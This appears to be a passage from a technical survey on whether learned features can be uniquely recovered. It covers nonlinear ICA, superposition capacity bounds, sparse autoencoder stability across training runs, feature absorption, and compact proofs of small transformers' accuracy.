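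Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that a label can make the factors recoverable from nonlinear mixtures too. The factors must be independent once the label is known, and the label must change their distributions in enough different ways. For ten Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change, the theorem requires at least 21 values of the label. If only the means change, the cloud of factor values moves but stays round, so the rotation remains undetectable. In a simulation with five factors and 40 labelled segments, the factors their method recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three kinds of VAE without labels failed. They later found an error in their proof that the theorem also covers discrete observations, and withdrew that claim.

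Interventions can provide similar information. Photographing a block before and after repainting it shows which aspects of the picture change with colour. This requires someone to change the factors separately, or to find data in which they change separately. Joshi and colleagues give the example of pairs of texts that differ in sentiment and topic. If the two always change together, no method can use those pairs to separate them.

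How much we can recover depends on the kind of change. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, data from varied environments determine exactly which factors influence which others. But each recovered factor may still be mixed with some of its neighbours in that network of influences. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) describes interventions that don't help at all. For example, rotating every point in the round Gaussian cloud by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre leaves the cloud unchanged. This is still true after an intervention that spreads the cloud equally in all directions, so the intervention can't reveal the rotation.

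Another approach restricts the mixing function, for example by assuming that it is sparse, so that each factor affects only some of the observed variables. If one sensor records s1 and another records s2, then u and v each affect both sensors, so choosing the factors with fewer influences selects s1 and s2. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that assumptions of this kind can make factors in nonlinear mixtures identifiable without side information. Sparsity is less plausible for photographs, where lighting can affect every pixel.

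Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, don't require the factors to be independent. They assume that small changes in different factors move the observation in perpendicular directions, and that every combination of factor values can occur. (They also need a technical condition on how the factors interact.)

Their example is a ball on a field. We can describe its position by coordinates x and y, or by its distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions meet the first condition, because x and y change in perpendicular directions, and so do distance and angle. But on a rectangular field, every x can occur with every y, while the greatest distances occur only at the angles that point towards the corners. The second condition therefore selects x and y. On a circular field it would favour distance and angle, even though the ball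 moves in the same way.

Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on simulated data that met their assumptions. Models with and without the perpendicularity constraint fitted the data equally well, but the constrained models recovered the factors much better, often almost perfectly. Dependence between the factors made little difference.

They also removed a feature of VAEs that encourages perpendicular effects, while keeping the pressure towards independence. One disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on pictures of 3D shapes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on simpler shapes. This is fairly good evidence that when VAEs separate factors, independence isn't the only reason.

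Simon and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the impossibility results, but it seems more like an example of what Locatello and colleagues asked for, because it adds explicit assumptions. The simulations support the mathematics, but they can't show that the factors behind real data meet those assumptions.

All these theorems also assume unlimited data. Simon and colleagues' theorem for dependent factors requires the factors to have a bounded range. We could meet that requirement for the two Gaussians by discarding values more than 5 standard deviations from the mean. The data would then fill a square, and we could identify the original axes from its corners. But fewer than three points in a million would fall in the parts of the square that distinguish those axes from rotated ones.

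### Factors inside a trained network

A network's activations are data too, so someone who only records them faces the same problem. Joshi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can remix its internal variables in any invertible way and undo the remixing in its decoder without changing the reconstruction error. The penalty in a sparse autoencoder rules out many of these remixings, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that retraining can still produce a different dictionary.

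An interpreter with white-box access can read a network's weights as well as record its activations. Suppose a layer's activations are the Gaussians s1 and s2, and the next layer computes only ReLU(s1 + s2). The activations favour no particular axes, but the interpreter can see from the weights that the network uses s1 + s2 and ignores s1 − s2. The observer in Locatello and colleagues' theorem can't get this information.

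But suppose the next layer has three units, which read s1, s2 and s1 + s2. The weights show exactly what each unit reads, but not whether the sum is a third feature or just a combination of two. The same question arises with colour, which we can describe by amounts of red, green and blue, or by hue, saturation and brightness. A network might use some of each. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), interpretability studies commonly assume, without saying so, that features cannot be split into simpler ones.

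Interventions don't remove the need for such an assumption either. The identifiability theorems concern interventions on the process that produces the data, such as repainting a block. An interpreter who overwrites activations has to choose a direction first, and in the network with three units, a change to s1, to s2 or to their sum can affect the output. The interpreter can also change the input, for example by rewriting a sentence in the past tense, but this already treats tense as a separate factor.

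Separating concepts in the activations also doesn't guarantee separate control over them. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two language models. Most features correlated with only one concept, though each concept was usually spread over about ten of them. The researchers then strengthened the feature most correlated with each concept and measured the effect on all the concepts.

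The selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the combined effects on the others, so a score of 1 means the two are equal. Average scores for different models and autoencoders ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, which means the side effects were generally larger in total than the intended effect. Strengthening two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects. The networks themselves may connect these concepts in later layers, in which case even a perfect list of features wouldn't give separate control. The test covered only four concepts in artificial sentences.

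How finely an interpreter needs to separate the factors depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a binary classifier needs only a representation that is correct up to a linear remixing and a shift, because a linear classifier can adapt to both. Steering a model may require finding only the group of directions that contains a concept, without separating the directions within it. Editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires isolating the individual factors, so it needs the strongest assumptions.

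## How many features a layer can carry

Separating features is harder when a layer has more of them than it has dimensions. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, note that researchers extracted about twelve million features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Whether a layer can carry that many depends on whether it has enough room to record which features are active, whether their directions interfere too much, and whether later layers can read the features and compute with them.

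Suppose a layer has d = 4,096 dimensions, and k = 100 of n = 1,000,000 possible features are active on each input.

### Recording which features are active

The number of ways to choose the 100 active features is

(1,000,000 × 999,999 × … × 999,901) / 100!

The product counts ordered choices, so dividing it by 100! gives the number of choices regardless of order. The base-2 logarithm of the result is the number of bits needed to specify one choice. The 100 factors contribute about 19.93 bits each, or 1,993 in total, and dividing by 100! subtracts 525, leaving about 1,470 bits.

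If each activation is a 16-bit number, the layer holds 65,536 bits, enough to name about 7,700 active features. If each activation lies between −1 and 1 and only steps of 0.1 are distinguishable, it has 21 possible values, and the layer still holds about 18,000 bits. Storage is therefore not the barrier here. (The precision matters because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a finite number of dimensions limits nothing if each activation can have unlimited digits.)

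But a code that uses this capacity efficiently may look like a compressed file, in which no part represents a single feature. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can use a feature much more easily if that feature has its own direction.

### Overlap between directions

The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their inner product, which is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if they are the same. At most 4,096 directions in the layer can be mutually orthogonal. For n directions in d dimensions, the Welch bound states that the largest overlap, ignoring signs, is at least

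√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

To see why, put the overlaps into an n-by-n table. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all d are equal, so it is at least n²/d. This sum also equals the sum of the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) other entries gives the average squared overlap, and the largest squared overlap must be at least this average.

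For three directions in a plane, the lower bound on the largest overlap is 0.5, which directions 120 degrees apart achieve. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.0156, an angle of 89.1 degrees. Random directions do nearly as well on average, but the largest overlap among their roughly 500 billion pairs would be around 0.11. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) uses finite field theory to construct d³ directions whose overlaps are all within a constant factor of 1/√d.

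### Reading the features back out

The simplest way to read a feature is to take the inner product of the activations with its direction. If the feature is on at strength 1, the result is 1 plus the feature's overlaps with the other active features. If every overlap were 0.0156, 100 of them with the same sign would add up to 1.56, which is larger than the signal. Usually the signs are mixed and the overlaps mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.16.

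That would be fine for one feature, but there are a million to read. With random directions and a threshold of 0.5, about 690 inactive features would appear active. Raising the threshold to 0.69 reduces the false alarms to about five but misses about two of the active features.

A somewhat wider layer would fix this for typical inputs. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that for any given set of active features and random directions, a linear readout is very likely to work if the number of dimensions is proportional to k log n.

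A readout that works for *every* set of k active features needs far more room. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that about k² log n dimensions are enough and that, for a fixed error tolerance ε, at least about (k²/log k)·log(n/k) are necessary. They allow each feature a separate "probe" direction for reading it, which may differ from the direction that represents it. Their lower bound works as follows:

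1. Make a table of how strongly each feature's probe responds to every feature. All the information passes through d dimensions, so the table has at most d independent rows.
2. A table with values near 1 on the diagonal and tiny values elsewhere needs many independent rows. If d is too small, every large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. By Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connections, some probe must then respond this strongly to at least 2k other features.
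4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. If those k features are active together, the error exceeds ε.

Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to each probe doesn't significantly help. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has this form, so Vompa argues that it faces the same limits as a linear readout. Transformers can implement more powerful decoders, so a language model could in principle use features that such an autoencoder can't read.

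More powerful decoders come from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a few weighted sums. They need only about k log(n/k) dimensions to recover k active features out of n. The number of bits needed to identify the active features grows at almost the same rate, so these decoders use the layer fairly efficiently.

One such decoder finds the strongest feature, subtracts its contribution and reads the remainder again. Suppose feature A has direction (1, 0) and feature B has direction (0.6, 0.8). If only A is on, the activations are (1, 0), and reading along B gives 0.6, as if B were weakly on. The decoder picks A first and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 0), so B's reading drops to 0. With only two features, the probe (0, 1.25) would also read B correctly, but with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, probes can't remove all the interference. Another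 decoder, basis pursuit, searches for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that exactly reproduces the activations.

In some layers, no decoder can always determine which features are on. For example, if three features have directions 120 degrees apart, having all three on at equal strength gives the same activations as having none on.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give precise constants for typical inputs and random directions. In this table, "ln" is the natural logarithm:

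| Task | Dimensions needed | For 100 active out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the features by basis pursuit | 2k ln(n/k) | 1,840 |
| Recover the features by linear readout and a threshold | k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))² | 6,900 |
| Read the AND of every pair of features directly | k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))² | 20,600 |

The formulas are exact only in the limit of very large numbers. A correction for finite sizes lowers the last two figures to about 5,000 and 13,800. The 4,096-dimensional layer is therefore wide enough for basis pursuit but slightly too narrow for a linear readout.

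The figures also depend on k staying small. If each of ten million features is active on one input in 10,000, then 1,000 are active at once on average, and every method needs at least ten times that many dimensions. Elhage and colleagues noted that when each feature has a fixed chance of being active, the number of features a layer can hold grows only in proportion to its number of dimensions.

### Computing with superposed features

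Reading the AND of two features is harder than reading one feature because the errors in the two readings add up, while the gap between "one is on" and "both are on" is still only 1. A network could avoid this by first removing the error from each feature separately, but then it would need a million units for the intermediate step.

Adler and Shavit study networks that keep everything in superposition, including the results. They use a counting argument to find a lower bound on the number of bits the weights need. Suppose a layer has to rearrange n features, for example by turning feature 1 into feature 7. There are n! possible rearrangements. If one architecture can carry out any of them depending on how its weights are set, the weights need at least log₂(n!) bits. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights holds about 268 million bits, so it can handle at most about 12 million features.

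Computing features takes more neurons than storing them because the activations only have to record the 100 features that are active now, while the weights must specify what happens to every feature that could ever be active. The number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the width of a layer, but the number of weights grows only with the square of the width. Adler and Shavit apply the same argument to lists of pairwise ANDs. For a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, a network with N neurons per layer can compute at most about N²/log N features, so computing M features takes at least about √(M log M) neurons per layer.

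They also construct a network that comes close to this limit, using about √M·log M neurons. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs feed into that set. A bias of −1 keeps those neurons at zero unless both inputs are on. The sets overlap a little, so the network averages over each set and uses thresholds to remove the resulting errors. But this version allows only two active inputs. For v active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about v·2^v, which is more than 10^32 for v = 100.

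The lower bound applies to an architecture that can compute *any* list of ANDs, but a single fixed task can need far fewer neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, consider the AND of every pair of n features. Each neuron in their network takes a random subset of the features as input and fires if at least two are on. To get the AND of one pair, they average the neurons connected to both features. They prove that about √n neurons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, though their abstract gives the weaker figure of n^(2/3). This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit, because "every pair" is one task and the weights don't have to encode a choice among many. The logarithmic factors matter in practice. A related construction for inputs not in superposition needs about (log₂ n)^8 neurons, which is 25 billion for a million features.

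Hänni and colleagues also prove that wide enough layers with random weights already make all these ANDs linearly readable. So even if a probe successfully reads "the text is in French and mentions a dog", the network may never use that combination.

### Superposition in trained networks

These constructions show what a network's weights could do, but training may produce different weights. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that learned to apply ReLU to 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the others, so its creators concluded that it was computing in superposition. A later study found that the training targets also contained a linear mixture of the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared without it. A third study removed the mixture but trained the network on the fourth power of each error instead of the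 square, so ignoring any input carried a heavy penalty. The resulting network did share neurons, with each input using five to seven and each neuron serving ten to twelve inputs. Small networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on details of the training objective.

Measuring superposition in a larger network is difficult because nobody has a list of its true features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train a sparse autoencoder and calculate each feature's share p of the total activation. They then convert the shares into an "effective" number of features:

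F = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. A value above 1 means the features must share dimensions.

In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true degree of superposition. In the language model Pythia-70M, it peaked in the early feedforward layers and then declined. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, it was at most about 1, and it fell sharply when a network switched from memorising its training examples to a general solution. Any errors in the autoencoder carry over to the measure. It also gives little weight to rare features, so it can greatly underestimate how many features a layer represents.

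Less direct evidence comes from how language models improve with size. In a layer of width d, the average squared overlap between random directions is 1/d, and one toy model predicts that the error due to interference is also proportional to 1/d. Shi and colleagues report that, across openly available language models, error fell in proportion to 1/d^0.91, close to the prediction. Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

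### Whether features are one-dimensional

The Welch bound and the readout results assume that each feature is a single direction with a strength. Researchers disagree about how often that is true. Shi and colleagues cite studies showing that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions.

A network could place the days of the week around a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday and "three days later" is a rotation by three-sevenths of a turn. One could count this as seven features (one for each day), two features (the coordinates) or one two-dimensional feature. A researcher could detect each day using seven separate directions, but a list of those directions would leave out the order of the days, which the rotation depends on.

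But a circle doesn't prove that the underlying features are multidimensional. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which one-dimensional features formed clusters and rings because some tended to occur together. Garg and colleagues argue that linear representations are expressive enough to be a serious basis for a theory of language models, since one layer can hold exponentially many readable features. A network could therefore represent everything with single directions, but this isn't evidence that real networks do. Existing studies don't establish how common the alternatives are.

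The counting arguments hold either way, because they depend on the number of features and not on their shape.

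## When features in superposition can be recovered uniquely

Decoding a layer's features requires knowing their directions. Someone studying a trained network starts with only the activations, and must infer both the directions and how strongly each is active. A sparse autoencoder estimates both by approximating the activations x as Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and the code z lists their strengths, most of which are zero. If very different dictionaries or codes fit equally well, a good fit is weak evidence about which features the network has.

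Codes can be ambiguous even when the dictionary is known. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1). The activations (1.6, 0.8) equal A + B, but they also equal 1.6·A + 0.8·C. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the activations exactly, but B is on in one and C is on in the other. If only one feature is on at a time, the ambiguity disappears, because no two of the directions are parallel.

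### Conditions for a unique code

The oldest guarantee uses the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two directions, ignoring signs. If a code has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features, every other code for the same activations has more. The proof is short:

1. If two codes give the same activations, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of directions that adds up to zero.
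2. In that combination, the other directions must cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Each overlaps it by at most μ, so this takes at least 1/μ of them.
3. The two codes therefore have at least 1 + 1/μ active features between them, and at most one code can have fewer than half that number.

In the example, μ is 0.8 and the limit is 1.125, so only codes with one active feature are guaranteed to be unique. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that μ is at least 0.0156, so the guarantee covers at most 32 active features. Random directions have a largest overlap of around 0.11, which lowers the limit to about five. The result therefore doesn't guarantee uniqueness for a layer with 100 active features. Its codes may still be unique, because coherence depends only on the pair of directions that overlap most.

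The restricted isometry property can guarantee uniqueness for many more active features. A dictionary D has this property if, for some δ below 1, the squared length of Dz is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of z for every code z with at most s active features. Suppose two codes, each with k active features, gave the same activations. Their difference would have at most 2k active features, and D would map it to zero. If the property holds for s = 2k, the difference must be zero, so the two codes are identical.

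Suitable random dictionaries have the property, but a trained dictionary might not, and checking whether it does is NP-hard. For 4,096 directions and 40 active features, a direct check would have to examine about 10^170 groups of 80 directions.

Learning the dictionary as well adds ambiguity, and uniqueness then also depends on the data. If only one of A, B and C is active at a time, the activations lie on three rays, and the directions are visible on a plot. If two are active at a time, the activations spread over the region between A and C. A dictionary with only A and C then reconstructs every point exactly, so B isn't needed for reconstruction. If two features are always on together in the same proportion, a single direction for their sum fits just as well and gives a sparser code. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) mentions some very general uniqueness results, but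 they apply to new formulations of dictionary learning, not the standard one.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability for sparse autoencoders by comparing two autoencoders of the same kind, trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. That kind of autoencoder is nearly identifiable if the features can be reordered and some signs flipped so that the two dictionaries are nearly equal and the two codes are nearly equal for almost every input. Because this definition doesn't refer to true features, researchers can estimate identifiability on real networks.

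The definition mentions codes separately because a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. The proof uses four directions in one plane, such as the three above plus E = (0.8, 0.6). The activations (1.4, 1.4) equal both 1.4·A + 1.4·C and B + E. If coefficients can be negative, either pair reproduces every point in the plane. One encoder could always use A and C while another always used B and E. They would share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well, but never have an active feature in common. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce them.

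For a positive result, Nelson and colleagues require the restricted isometry property only for combinations that occur in the data, namely the features active on one input together with those active on another. This is much easier to measure. If two autoencoders satisfy it, reconstruct accurately enough and receive varied enough data, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree:

1. Each set of k active features spans a flat, k-dimensional patch of activation space.
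2. Both autoencoders reconstruct the same activations, so each patch of the first nearly coincides with a patch of the second.
3. Two patches that share exactly one feature meet in a line, which is that feature's direction.
4. The matching patches of the second autoencoder meet in nearly the same line, so it has nearly the same feature.

After a conference accepted the paper, its authors formalised the proofs in Lean, a proof checker, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their assumption about varied data was too weak and repaired it.

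The required accuracy is a bigger obstacle to applying the theorem. With 40 active features and activations scaled to length 1, the bound in the proof requires every reconstruction error to be below about 0.007. The lowest mean squared error that the paper's autoencoders achieved on the language model Pythia-160M was 0.148, which means a typical error of about 0.38. So the theorem suggests what might make autoencoders more stable, but it doesn't apply to the ones trained in the paper.

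Their experiments started with a standard "TopK" autoencoder, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. They allowed negative coefficients, then added a penalty for violating the relaxed isometry condition, and finally replaced the encoder with one that refines its code in five steps. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and the real data came from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above. "Codes" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, and "dictionary" is the average similarity of matched directions.

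| Autoencoder | Synthetic: codes | Synthetic: dictionary | Pythia: codes | Pythia: dictionary | DINOv2: codes | DINOv2: dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Negative coefficients | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Isometry penalty | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

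On synthetic data, the full method is almost perfectly stable. On real activations, it is less stable than the standard autoencoder, even though it reconstructs them better. The largest gain in stability on Pythia came from allowing negative coefficients, which made reconstruction slightly worse. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mostly to the difficulty of optimisation. Another possibility is that real activations aren't sparse sums of 4,096 directions, in which case better optimisation might not help.

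### How sparse the true features must be

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study when an autoencoder finds the true features, rather than just the same features each time. In their model, each true feature is independently zero with probability S, and the layer holds a linear mixture of the features. They analyse a simplified autoencoder with no biases or sparsity penalty. When the features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, an optimal autoencoder reads each feature along its own direction.

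Even this optimal solution can get the strengths wrong. Suppose feature 1 has its own dimension, while features 2 and 3 share another with opposite signs. If the three strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the layer's activations are 0.5 and 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The autoencoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reproduce the activations exactly, but they omit feature 3 and make feature 1 look strongest when feature 2 is. No decoder could reliably do better, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 for features 2 and 3 would produce the same activations.

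Cui and colleagues prove that as S, the probability that a feature is off, approaches 1, the autoencoder recovers the features fully and the solution is unique up to reordering. The proof works because almost every input then has at most one active feature. With many features, this requires extreme sparsity. If a million features are each off 99.99% of the time, an input still has 100 active features on average. For inputs with two or more active features to be rare, each feature would have to be on for far fewer than one input in a million.

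The theorem also assumes that no two directions have a positive overlap. A space of d dimensions can hold at most 2d such directions, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold only 8,192 features, far fewer than researchers think large models have. The theorem therefore offers little assurance that autoencoders work on real networks, though it doesn't show that they fail.

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions that mix more features. This reduces the incentive to reconstruct the mixture at the expense of the features behind it. They report that the change made the learned features easier to interpret. Reweighting can't restore information that the layer has lost, as in the example with features 2 and 3.

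### Training the same autoencoder twice

The simplest test of uniqueness is to retrain with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the initial weights and kept the data and its order fixed. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize their average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees) each time.

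Separate training runs shared 42% of their features for an autoencoder with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, but only 30% for one with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Adding more runs reduced the number of unmatched features slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in no other run. The shared fraction fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

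Features with no close match in the other run were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but the closest feature in the other run was almost unrelated to it. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that another run would produce the same feature.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features of TopK autoencoders on language-model activations, given suitable design choices. But runs can disagree on many features even when the average similarity is high. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, the standard autoencoder on Pythia had an average similarity of 0.81, yet two runs typically agreed on only about 23 of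 the 40 features active on an input.

The largest of these studies suggests that much of the instability is fairly harmless. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. With much more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

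Stability depended strongly on the type of autoencoder. An older design, which uses ReLU and penalises large coefficients, had 81% stable features and 0.3% unstable ones, but it explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89%. Choosing an autoencoder for its stability alone can therefore mean a worse reconstruction.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did little damage. Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far more, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and capital letters.

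Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. To find out why, the researchers created synthetic data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. As with A, B and C, a crowded plane allows many equally good choices of direction. This shows that shared planes can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in real models. For some purposes, it may be better to report the region than the individual features.

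### Features that are stable but wrong

If a network has one true list of features, a method that reliably finds it must return the same list on every run. But stability between runs doesn't show that a method is reliable, because every run can make the same mistake. For example, a method that always returned the coordinate axes would be perfectly stable, whatever the network did. Shi and colleagues describe a less obvious case, a type of autoencoder whose reported stability came from giving every run the same starting dictionary. Its stability advantage disappeared when the runs started independently.

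Retraining catches some errors that other tests miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatically generated feature descriptions could still score well.

Retraining could easily repeat feature absorption, an error that can occur when one feature is active only if another is. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" by orthogonal directions w1 and w2, each with strength 1. On *short*, both features are active, so the activations are w1 + w2. An accurate dictionary contains w1 and w2, and its code for *short* has a total strength of 2. Another dictionary contains w1 and w1 + w2, and its code for *short* uses only the second direction, with strength 1. Both dictionaries use w1 for other words beginning with S.

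Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the second uses fewer active features and a smaller total strength. (If we scale its second direction to length 1, the strength on *short* becomes 1.41, which is still below 2.) A penalty on either quantity therefore pushes independent runs towards the second dictionary. Its first feature looks like "starts with S" but is inactive on *short*, even though the true directions don't overlap. Nelson and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that each feature sometimes occurs without the other.

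Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One feature detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on *short*, where a feature specific to that word did. Removing the specific feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other feature had little effect. The specific feature lost its influence once the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from it. Average absorption rates across many dictionaries reached about 35%, and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. These rates depend on hand-set thresholds and come only from a spelling task, so absorption may be more or less common in other tasks. Anyone who monitored a model with a general feature like the one for S would miss the cases that another feature had absorbed.

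An autoencoder feature can match a true direction almost perfectly and still not respond when it should. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy network with known features, 22 of which the network represented well in eight dimensions. For each of the 22, a good autoencoder had a direction with a similarity of at least 0.90. But when Bal presented the features one at a time, two of the matched directions, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never became active, so removing them had no effect.

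The toy network stored some features in pairs with opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned one direction for each pair. Bal's measure of similarity ignores signs, so each learned direction counted as a match for both features in its pair. But the encoder outputs only positive strengths, so it responded to only one of the two. More training would make the match more exact without changing this. An encoder that allows negative coefficients, like the one in Nelson and colleagues' experiments, could in principle respond to both.

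The silent directions were still useful for control. When Bal set one of them to a negative value, the output for the missing feature changed about 310 times as much as the outputs for other features on average. A direction can therefore be excellent for steering a feature even when it is useless for monitoring it, so each use needs its own test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly recommends testing the effects of removing or activating a feature, in addition to reporting stability across seeds.

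Bal also gives a much higher failure rate, 77%, for a deliberately degraded autoencoder. This would be misleading as a share of recovered features because it counts 17 silent directions among all 22 matched pairs, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the 0.90 threshold. In a more careful rerun, 3 of the 18 features that passed were silent, compared with 2 of 22 for the good autoencoder. Bal also tested 83 concepts in a published autoencoder for GPT-2, using a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven passed, and one of those was silent. Seven is too few to estimate a rate. Bal also had to estimate the true directions from example sentences, because they are unknown in GPT-2.

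## What can be proved or estimated about one particular network

Hardness results rule out a fast method that works for every network in a class, but a particular network in that class may still have a short proof that it behaves well. For example, the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses never outputs less than 1 if no assignment makes the formula true. Suppose eight of the clauses use only x1, x2 and x3, and cover all eight ways of negating or not negating them. Whatever values the three variables have, exactly one of those clauses fails. Anyone can therefore confirm that the output stays at 1 or above by reading those eight clauses, without trying any of the 2^100 assignments.

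Some well-behaved networks probably have no short proof that they behave well. But the networks people care about may still have one, and knowing how a network works can help people find it.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They tried to prove how accurate each model is over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

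Each model has one attention step and no feedforward network. It attends mostly to the largest number and outputs whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so on the input 40, 12, 7, 25, 40 gets about 100 million times as much attention as 25. The largest number is harder to pick out when others are close to it. On 40, 39, 39, 39, only about 53% of the attention goes to 40.

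Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. These three show the range, with guarantees averaged over the models:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |

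The second proof relies on attention being a weighted average. Whether a wrong answer scores higher than the right one depends on the sign of a sum that has one term for each number in the input. The sum for 40, 12, 7, 25 is the average of the sums for 40, 12, 12, 25 and 40, 7, 7, 25, so if the model gets the last two inputs right, it must get the first right too. (Order has a small effect, which the proof covers by assuming the worst order.) It is therefore enough to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, which gives at most 262,144 combinations. That limit would be the same for inputs of ten numbers, of which there are more than 10^18.

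The third proof takes much less computation because it doesn't go through all those combinations. Numbers far below the largest get very little attention, so the proof groups them and assumes that the most harmful one is present, although this worst case may never occur.

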